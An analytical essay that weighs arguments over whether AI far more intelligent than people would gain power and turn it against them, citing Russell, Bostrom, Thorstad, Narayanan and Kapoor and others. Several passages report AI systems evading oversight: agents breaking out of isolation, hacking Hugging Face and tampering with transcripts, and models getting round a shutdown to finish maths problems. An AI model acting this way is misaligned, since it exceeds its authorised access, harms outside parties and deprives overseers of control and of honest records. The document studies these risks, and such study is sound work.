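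Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses what he calls the gorilla problem to illustrate how greater intelligence can lead to control. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that the survival of gorillas now depends on what people do, although a gorilla is far stronger than a person. People cleared forests and hunted for meat, which required no hatred of gorillas, and the gorillas could not understand or prevent what was happening. There are more mountain gorillas now than in the 1980s because people decided to protect them, but people could reverse that decision.

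Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people could build Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider because they plan, learn, explain and cooperate in ways that other species can't. He adds that human brains are limited in cell count, energy and signal speed, and that a machine need not share those limits.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the boldest case that greater intelligence brings power over people. They think we can be confident of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as we can be confident of losing to a top chess program without predicting its moves. Similarly, an Aztec who saw the first Spanish ships could not have guessed that the Spanish had guns.

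The argument that greater intelligence brings power over people works only if better thinking keeps improving results. It does in chess, but a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because the child can already play perfectly. The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is an awkward example too, since the Spaniards weren't cleverer than the Aztecs. They had steel, horses, guns, thousands of local allies and smallpox. The conquest shows that a small group with unfamiliar means can bring down an empire, which is alarming, but it doesn't show that intelligence alone supplies those means.

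### Five routes from thought to power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described six "cognitive superpowers". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Most proposed routes to power start from one of these, and each needs something besides intelligence.

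A machine that understood physics or biology much better than people do might design weapons or sources of energy that nobody could match. But invention is often held back by things other than a lack of good ideas. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever the drug's designer. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take the danger very seriously, but they allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it would still have to wait for experiments, materials and permits. The group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Software and mathematics involve far fewer such delays.

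Persuasion would let a machine act through people. AI has already changed opinions more than champion debaters did, but its listeners had little to lose by changing their minds. A machine seeking power would have to get particular people to make sacrifices while others warned them against it. But persuading a few people in the right positions might be enough.

Money can buy labour, computers and influence, and a machine that traded or worked better than people could earn a lot of it. But software generally can't own property, so a person or company would have to hold the money, at least at first. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model in which the strong take from the weak, and points out that a machine must use resources to learn how to take things. A machine that starts small must therefore get enough from weak parties before it can challenge strong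 ones, and during that time people could notice and stop it.

Computer intrusion is the route to power with the best evidence behind it, and it needs nobody's consent. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity evaluations in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gaining power this way would still require attackers to stay ahead of defenders, who will also have AI. Even an AI that could break into any computer system would still be far from ruling people.

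Numbers and speed could strengthen all the other routes. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) summarises Bostrom's distinction between machines that think faster than people, machines that think in large groups, and machines that can do what people can't. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The estimate assumes that the work divides well among so many, but Chan and colleagues admit that extra researchers often duplicate one another's efforts.

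### Why the physicists aren't in charge

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, objects in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* that if intelligence brought power, we would expect the cleverest people to have the most of it. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he argues, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the people who have the most of it clearly don't rule. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together, and a president has it because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate.

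But physicists are only slightly cleverer than politicians, while people are far cleverer than gorillas. Within a narrow range of intelligence, other qualities decide who has power. Similarly, height matters a great deal to who gets into a professional basketball team, but it is a poor guide to who plays best, because nearly everyone in the team is tall. Physicists' lack of power over politicians is therefore no reassurance about machines far more intelligent than us. We still can't conclude that a much wider gap would bring power, because nobody has observed one between two parties that both have laws, armies and computers.

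A physicist is also only one person. One reader replied to Patel that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories, and that large groups have power that individuals lack. Patel's own example supports this. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. A million copies of an AI that was a brilliant engineer would be more like Britain than like Trevithick.

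Britain's engineers worked within a state and an economy that other people ran. The machines would likewise work for their owners at first, so the earliest threat may come from those owners. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a decisive lead in AI might let one state dominate the rest, and how fear of this could set rivals against each other before anyone had such a lead. Everyone else could then lose control of their affairs even if the machines obeyed their owners exactly.

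### AI as normal technology

Floridi thinks ultraintelligent machines are science fiction, but he accepts the link between intelligence and power. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), he agrees that we would be in deep trouble if such a machine appeared. But he thinks we would also be in trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and he sees no more reason to expect the machine than the Horsemen.

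Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take almost the opposite position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but deny that capability has to turn into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do.

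This weakens the gorilla comparison. People with brains much like ours lived alongside gorillas for most of our species' history without deciding the gorillas' fate. Russell's defenders can answer that gorillas never accumulated technology because of the limits of their minds. Intelligence then looks necessary but not sufficient for human power, since people also needed a very long time and much shared knowledge. A machine might need less time, because it can start with nearly everything people have written down. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that much of what organisations know isn't written down.

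They also expect AI to spread slowly. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and then companies and laws have to adapt. With electricity, this took decades. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practice, but they have taken more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

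The main answer to this, reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that very capable systems might remove the obstacles themselves by adapting to each workplace and learning on the job. Adoption has already been fast in one industry. By Anthropic's own count, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. But an AI company is about the easiest place for AI to spread, and hospitals and courts will be much harder.

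Slow adoption protects people only from power they hand over. A machine can break into a network without anyone having agreed to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on restrictions as well, so their forecast depends partly on people taking their advice. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, and that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. If companies give AI systems wide access to save money, the world will look less normal than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

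They make two predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. They think AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already near the limit of what is possible. They see forecasting as more like noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly, than chess. AI's recent successes in forecasting and persuasion are some evidence against this idea but don't refute it.

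### Whether self-improvement would run away

The word "unquestionably" is the weak point in Good's argument, because he showed only that there would be some gains and needed to show that they would not shrink. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better still, and the gain keeps halving. The improvement never stops, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

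The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He shows how much growth this would take. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In a model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such growth tends to stop. In 1960, a well-known model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

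Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put more people and money into research as it became eighteen times less productive.

He thinks an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't produced evidence to match, though he doesn't say such an explosion is impossible. He seems right about Bostrom's curve. But the argument for fear could succeed with much less, because a machine could be very hard to stop without being a thousand times more intelligent than people, whatever that would mean. Also, the chip companies had to hire and train human researchers, which is slow. If machines can do the research,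 the number of researchers could grow much faster than the problems get harder.

Whether it would is partly a question of measurement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the feedback in economists' terms. Better algorithms let a company train a model of the same ability with less computing power. Let *a* be the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly changes the rate of further improvement. It also makes AI models *b* per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up research on algorithms by *c* per cent. Progress accelerates by itself, with no extra people or computers, if

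*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

The threshold is 1 because, above it, doubling the quality of algorithms more than doubles the pace of improvement. With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*, the total is 0.8 and growth slows down. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, *c* rises to 1.6, the total becomes 1.2 and growth speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough calculation with real data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the arrival of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 per cent. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they see signs that it is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.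 Even then, AI might improve quickly only at narrow tasks such as optimising code, without improving much at the broader work that would give it influence.

Chan and colleagues also think the threshold lies ahead, and that newer systems are probably approaching it. Their view is not entirely independent, since Cunningham and colleagues thank Chan for comments on their paper. Chan's group also considers a later time when AI does all the research. Progress would then accelerate if the automated workforce grew fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which they express as a number, *r*, being above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

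Several things could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Large training runs can take three months or more. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if the tests have to grow in proportion to the models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the tests have to grow this way, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require the companies to report more. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit when people believe AI is about to become enormously powerful, but the paper acknowledges these gaps.

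The present speed of progress doesn't answer the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses another model to show that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. Some forecasters are nevertheless confident. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title.

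### The off switch

Turing noted in passing that people could cut the power to a dangerous machine. Today this is a good safeguard, because the strongest models run in enormous data centres owned by a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest automatic safeguards, including circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold and fail-safes that put it into a safe state when it malfunctions. They would also give each system access only to what its task requires. They think this kind of control isn't particularly hard.

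Depending on a machine makes it harder to switch off. A government could probably shut down its country's banks, but it would need an extraordinary reason, because so much else would stop with them. If machines came to run payments, hospital supplies and power stations, people would put up with a lot before switching the machines off.

Foresight causes a different problem, because a machine with a long-term aim could work out that it won't achieve the aim if someone switches it off. It would then have a reason to avoid arousing suspicion, or to make sure in advance that the switch wouldn't stop it. This doesn't require a wish to live, just as a chess program can protect its king several moves before an attack without feeling fear. The worry applies only to machines that pursue aims over long periods and know enough about their own situation.

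People also have to know when to use the switch. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done. The break-in was discovered anyway, but people shouldn't count on that with a machine that is much better at anticipating them.

### Losing control without being outwitted

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any machine trying to seize power. This scenario is close to what Butler imagined.

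They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because neither can function without people. For more than a century, around 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because somebody pays for the buyer's own work. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to provide what people want.

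People could lose power to machines without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Young people have less reason to train for work that machines may soon do, so fewer people could take that work back. A state funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less and has less reason to listen to them. The companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to protect people's place in the economy through politics.

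Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, people might remain rich, through investments or payments from the state, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the second, machines might outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities. Only the second is obviously a catastrophe, but Kulveit and colleagues regard the first as an enormous loss too, because humanity would no longer direct its own future. Some people might still accept the first if they lived well.

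Slow adoption offers little protection against this process, which is slow by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the mechanism when they write that people who must approve every action an AI takes will either approve without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. Patel also expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. This prospect is no more comforting than a single AI outthinking everyone, which he presents as less realistic.

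The claim that people would lose their political power along with their jobs is more doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most influential voters in many democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need other people to work, and that there has never been a democracy that needed almost no workers. Even so, people would have many years to notice what was happening and change the law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a war or a chip shortage could interrupt.

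### Which links have support

Some of this rests on good evidence. Machines already outthink people in several fields, and human intelligence, combined with knowledge and tools built up over a very long time, gave our species power over others. Intrusion has happened in a real case, and careful experiments on persuasion found modest effects that faded. AI companies have begun handing work over to machines, which now write most of their code.

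The claim that machines would surpass human intelligence by a very wide margin is conjecture. It rests on models with uncertain inputs, and the best available estimate puts the feedback from AI improving AI below the level at which it would sustain itself. The claim that a machine could defeat any human attempt to stop it is also conjecture, and is harder to test. The comparison with gorillas does little to settle it, because gorillas had no access to our plans, no control over our food supply and no other humans working for them. People have something like all three for the machines they build, at least for now.

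Gradual disempowerment would remain a danger even if both of these conjectures were false. It depends on a different conjecture, that people would keep handing over one function after another even after they had seen what they were losing.

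## Whether a machine that outthinks people would act against them

A machine that could defeat any human attempt to stop it would be dangerous only if it did something people needed to stop. Parents could easily take everything their small children own, but hardly any do. So the case for fear also needs the claim that such a machine would use its advantage against human interests. Some well-known scientists think this claim rests on a confusion about what intelligence is.

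### Intelligence without ambition

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) complains that tales of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of attaining a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else. Humanity does produce occasional despots, but Pinker attributes them to the way natural selection shaped the human brain, not to intelligence. He finds it telling that so few people who predict disaster imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

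LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued much the same in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain rank, so people easily confuse it with the wish to gain rank. Orangutans and elephants are also intelligent, but orangutans live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance, while female Asian elephants cooperate closely without any clear hierarchy. Machines never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

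A machine could be dangerous without resenting its makers or enjoying ruling them, just as people harmed gorillas without hating them. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) compares such a machine to a heat-seeking missile, which needs no emotions to hit its target.

If goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker assumes, a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate us. The premise also supports his opponents' case, because such a machine need not care about us either.

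### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

Philosophers call Pinker's premise the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and use all of it to count the grains of sand on a beach.

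Many people's first reaction is that such an intelligent machine would surely notice that counting sand is pointless. Some philosophers would go further and say that there are objective moral truths, and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. Bostrom replies that even if these philosophers are right, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the kind of understanding that morality requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preference seems irrational, but he might still be brilliant at arranging his week to satisfy it.

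A less philosophical objection to the orthogonality thesis is stronger. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but whether we should be afraid depends on which are likely. Bostrom accepts this distinction, though he thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values. So far, that isn't how machines have developed. Today's most capable systems learned from vast amounts of human writing, and nobody has built a generally capable machine interested only in pi. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also points out that if people train a machine for a task, it seems more likely to desire to perform that task than to have a desire picked at random. The orthogonality thesis therefore removes the hope that machines will become kind simply by becoming clever, but it doesn't establish how worried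 we should be.

### A robot that fetches coffee

The second part of the argument is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals may pursue the same means. Bostrom's list of these means includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Russell explains the idea with a household robot in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). Here is his example with invented numbers:

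1. The robot's only aim is to fetch coffee. There is a one in ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way.
2. If it leaves its off switch alone, the coffee arrives 90 per cent of the time.
3. If it first disables the switch, and nobody can do anything about that, the coffee always arrives.
4. Nothing except coffee counts in the robot's calculation, so it disables the switch.
5. The result would be the same if the aim were to post a letter or cure a disease, because a robot that is off can't do those things either.

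At no step does the robot need a wish to live or to rule.

The conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose people notice the tampering one time in five and stop the robot. Disabling the switch then gets the coffee only 80 per cent of the time, so the robot leaves the switch alone. A cleverer robot with the same aim that gets caught only one time in a hundred would disable the switch, because doing so would succeed 99 per cent of the time. Good behaviour from a weak machine is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

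Suppose that the first robot, the one nobody could catch, also cares a little about people being able to stop it. Let a delivered coffee be worth 1 and a working switch 0.2. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 + 0.2, or 1.1 on average, and disabling it is worth only 1, so the robot leaves it alone. A modest concern for something else can therefore block the argument, as long as the robot gains little by resisting. If the robot cared a hundred times more about its aim than about the switch, that concern would not be enough.

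Even a simple goal can be unsafe. Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* imagines a machine whose only task is to put one strawberry on a plate. If it tries to make success as likely as possible, it can always do slightly better by seizing more computers to check whether the strawberry is really there. The obvious remedy, building a machine that stops when the result is good enough, also needs care, because building a second machine that does not stop might be an effective way to get a good enough result.

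### Having power and going after it

Bostrom argues that because resources would help nearly any agent, many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow thinks this inference is bad. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values his time more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or redesign itself, since that would delay the milk.

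Defenders can say that fetching milk is too quick and easy to be a fair test, because the reason to gather resources gets stronger as a goal takes longer and faces more obstacles. Gallow sets such examples aside and asks what we should expect a superintelligent agent to do if we know nothing about its desires and treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that rational choice would make the agent somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and keep more choices open for later, but he finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. He thinks this supports Bostrom's pessimism weakly at best.

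Other critics concede even less. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that an agent must preserve its goals to be rational about means. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts can support its frightening conclusion.

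Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a similar method and is more sympathetic. He models an agent, again with randomly generated goals, that chooses whatever gives the best average result by its own standards. He shows that such an agent tends to seek power, on several definitions of power. But the result often predicts little, because we can't always tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A ship gives more power than a printing press to someone who wants to cross the sea, but less to someone who wants to start a newspaper. The argument is strongest in the situation people fear most, when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

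However, nobody will choose a machine's goals at random. Random goals represent complete ignorance, and we know something about machines that we train ourselves. Tarsney himself is unsure how much weight to give the larger argument for catastrophe, partly because undesirable tendencies may not be very hard to remove.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would be useful to agents with many different goals, that such agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Thorstad finds money very useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and only partly because it would be difficult.

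He is right that each claim needs its own argument. But his examples are all people, and, as he says, the other things people value restrain them. The coffee robot example illustrated the same thing with a value of 0.2. So a great deal depends on whether machines will value those other things strongly enough.

### Where a wrong goal could come from

Researchers call a machine "misaligned" if it has goals that people did not intend or would not want. Small misalignments are common. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for seeing as few tomatoes in need of water as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

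In a more alarming example from Russell, people ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model, whether it would consider infecting people if it were a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. Its answer was that it would not, because unnecessary harm would defeat the purpose. He concludes that errors like the one with the bucket come from very simple systems, and that we can't assume a far more capable machine would interpret instructions so crudely.

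This deals well with the fear that a machine will take us too literally, but it is less reassuring about how a machine will act. Giving a sensible answer to a question about tumours is much easier than behaving sensibly for days when an obstacle is in the way of a high score. People sometimes cheat even when they can explain why cheating is wrong.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that moving on to the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further questions between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent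 for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

Thorstad doesn't find this very worrying. The models had a task to finish, and nobody had given them a reason to stop. Nothing bad would have happened if they went on, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. All of this counts against the idea that the machines were desperate to survive. Still, the behaviour looks quite like the coffee robot's, because a shutdown would have kept the models from finishing their task, and the most capable ones usually got round it until somebody told them not to.

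### Expecting the problem to be solved

Pinker thinks it would be bizarre if engineers did not build in safeguards as they went along. Makers of table saws and food processors did so with common sense and no new moral philosophy. But a machine that outthinks people poses a new problem because, unlike a table saw, it could look for ways around its safeguards.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, makes a more careful case for optimism. He grants that we could probably do little about a superintelligence that decided to exterminate us, but he denies that progress in AI is likely to produce one with that goal. He also grants that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but he says we should ask instead whether we can reasonably expect to learn how, and he thinks we can. He compares this to expecting, in 2016, a battery that would take an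 electric car 600 kilometres. Nobody could build one yet, but battery makers had only to continue what they were doing. He contrasts this with building cages for live tyrannosaurs in the hope that someone will invent time travel, which would be unreasonable.

Agar's reason is that machines are much better at representing the world than at acting in it. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could tell you that Christchurch is a city in New Zealand, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar expects the first machines that act for themselves to be similarly clumsy. If one develops a nasty goal, he expects it to pursue that goal badly, so that people notice and programmers correct it. He adapts Turing's proposal to educate a machine like a child, and adds that programmers can also rewrite a machine's code, which parents can't do with a teenager. As machines become more capable,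 he expects them to keep one another in check, much as communities restrain their dangerous members.

Agar does not claim the risk is zero. He compares it to the risk of a morning run, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is worth it for most healthy people.

Some of this is now out of date. A modern neural network consists of billions of numbers that researchers still find hard to interpret, so there are no offending lines of code to rewrite. Moral education also assumes that a pupil learns the lesson the teacher intends. The *Skeptic* article describes a machine rewarded whenever its trainer presses a button. While the machine is weak, it gets the most rewards by pleasing the trainer. Once it is strong enough, it could get more by taking control of the button. Its earlier good behaviour would look the same whether it had learned to care about the trainer or about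 the button.

The comparison with batteries has a related weakness. If a new battery is worse than its makers hoped, the car stops and they find out. A machine that had learned the wrong lesson might pass every test while it was weak, when it would be easiest to correct. The comparison with a runner is also imperfect, because a runner risks only her own life, while a machine could endanger other people.

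### Letting the machine learn what people want

Russell thinks the mistake is giving a machine a fixed goal. In his *Scientific American* article, he proposes a machine whose only purpose is to realise human values. It would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. He expects such a machine to have an incentive to keep its off switch working.

Suppose a cleaning robot finds a box of old letters. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner would be glad to be rid of them, which counts as +10, and a 40 per cent chance that she would be upset, which counts as −10. If it throws them out straight away, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it waits for her to stop it or let it continue, and she knows what she wants, it throws them out only when she would be glad. The average is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot does better by leaving her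 in charge because it learns from her decision whether she wants the letters.

This also partly solves the problem of the button. Russell's robot treats its owner's choice as evidence about what she wants, so it would learn nothing about her wishes by forcing that choice.

But whether the robot defers to her depends on how unsure it is and how reliable she is. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident that she wants the letters gone, and she makes the wrong decision one time in twenty. Acting alone is worth 9.8 on average and waiting for her is worth about 9.4, so the robot does better by ignoring her. She benefits if its confidence is justified, but a robot that was 99 per cent confident and wrong would make the same calculation and destroy letters she wanted to keep.

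Russell acknowledges other difficulties. People are irrational and weak-willed, so their choices do not always show what they value. Their values conflict, and some people are evil and should not be imitated or helped. He still thinks machines could learn enough about human values, because there is a huge supply of books and films about people, and because companies have a financial reason to get this right. They would lose customers quickly if a domestic robot cooked the family cat.

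Torres is less hopeful, since philosophers have argued about values for more than 2,500 years without agreeing. Torres adds that getting values 90 per cent right may not be enough, just as dialling nine digits out of ten correctly does not connect you to someone 90 per cent like the person you wanted. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because most of us get along with doctors and neighbours who share only most of our values. But it depends on which values are missing. A self-driving car that did everything else well but did not avoid running people over would be dangerous. The part of Russell's proposal that matters most here is that a machine should let people change their minds and switch it off, which it can do without settling ethics.

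### The incidents of 2026

Agar and Russell wrote before there were machines on which to test these ideas properly. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 offers some evidence. METR, which investigated it, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents under evaluation had joined in and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them, rather than stealing the answers.

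Other evidence from the year is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, all of them in 10 of the runs. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", though it was assessing its own product.

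One reading of the break-in is that the test was badly run. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks, so it is not very surprising that they attacked something, and they were supposed to be isolated but weren't. On this reading, the sensible response is to fix the isolation rather than conclude that the agents were plotting against people. The other figures can support this reading too. Safety testers deliberately look for misbehaviour, so an 8 per cent rate of misbehaving runs does not predict the rate in ordinary use.

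The other reading is that these are cases of the harm without malice that Russell and Bostrom described. The agents had a narrow aim, and a real company unconnected to the test got in the way. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were interested in the scorer and had no grudge against Hugging Face or ambition to rule anyone. That is uncomfortably close to the story about the button.

The two readings are compatible. The faulty isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they were willing to break in. Fixing it would be worthwhile but would not change that willingness. It is also not much comfort that the harm required a mistake, because people will keep making mistakes like this one when they put machines to work outside laboratories.

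In Thorstad's terms, the incident is evidence that some machines pursue access and influence when these are useful, in ways that harm people. That is still far from evidence that they would pursue permanent control of humanity, as the catastrophic argument claims. METR also inferred the motive from what the agents did and wrote, and people can misjudge each other's motives even with far more evidence.

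Pinker and LeCun can fairly say that no drive to dominate appeared, but they were arguing against a danger that requires such a drive, and this harm happened without one. Agar was partly right, since OpenAI noticed the misbehaviour and held back a later model, which is the process of correction he predicted. But the agents were not too clumsy to do real damage, and when some misbehaved, hundreds of others joined in instead of restraining them.

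### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be true in his report on power-seeking AI, which he first made public in 2021. He divided the argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the claims are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Product so far |
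|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
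| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So Carlsmith arrived at about 5 per cent. In 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The multiplication is correct, but the method makes the answer look more certain than it is. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points would give about 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give just under 2 per cent. It is also hard to estimate each probability as if the earlier claims were true. The fifth figure, for example, should assume that misaligned machines are already seeking power on a large scale, and few people can say what they would expect in such a world.

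Adding steps also tends to make any conclusion look unlikely. Pinker does this when he considers a villain who builds an army of robots. The villain would have to be murderous and brilliant, find loyal accomplices, keep the plan secret and avoid bad luck, so the danger seems negligible. The *Skeptic* article notes that many routes may lead to the same outcome, and such a chain counts only one of them. Two independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each together give almost 10 per cent. Carlsmith's six claims leave out the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which no machine has to seek power.

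His first two figures now look low. Someone who raised both to 95 per cent and kept the rest would get about 9 per cent. Someone who also found Thorstad's criticisms convincing might put the third and fourth at 10 per cent each, and would then get about 0.3 per cent. The difference comes entirely from two guesses about how hard it is to give machines the right goals and what they will do if people fail.

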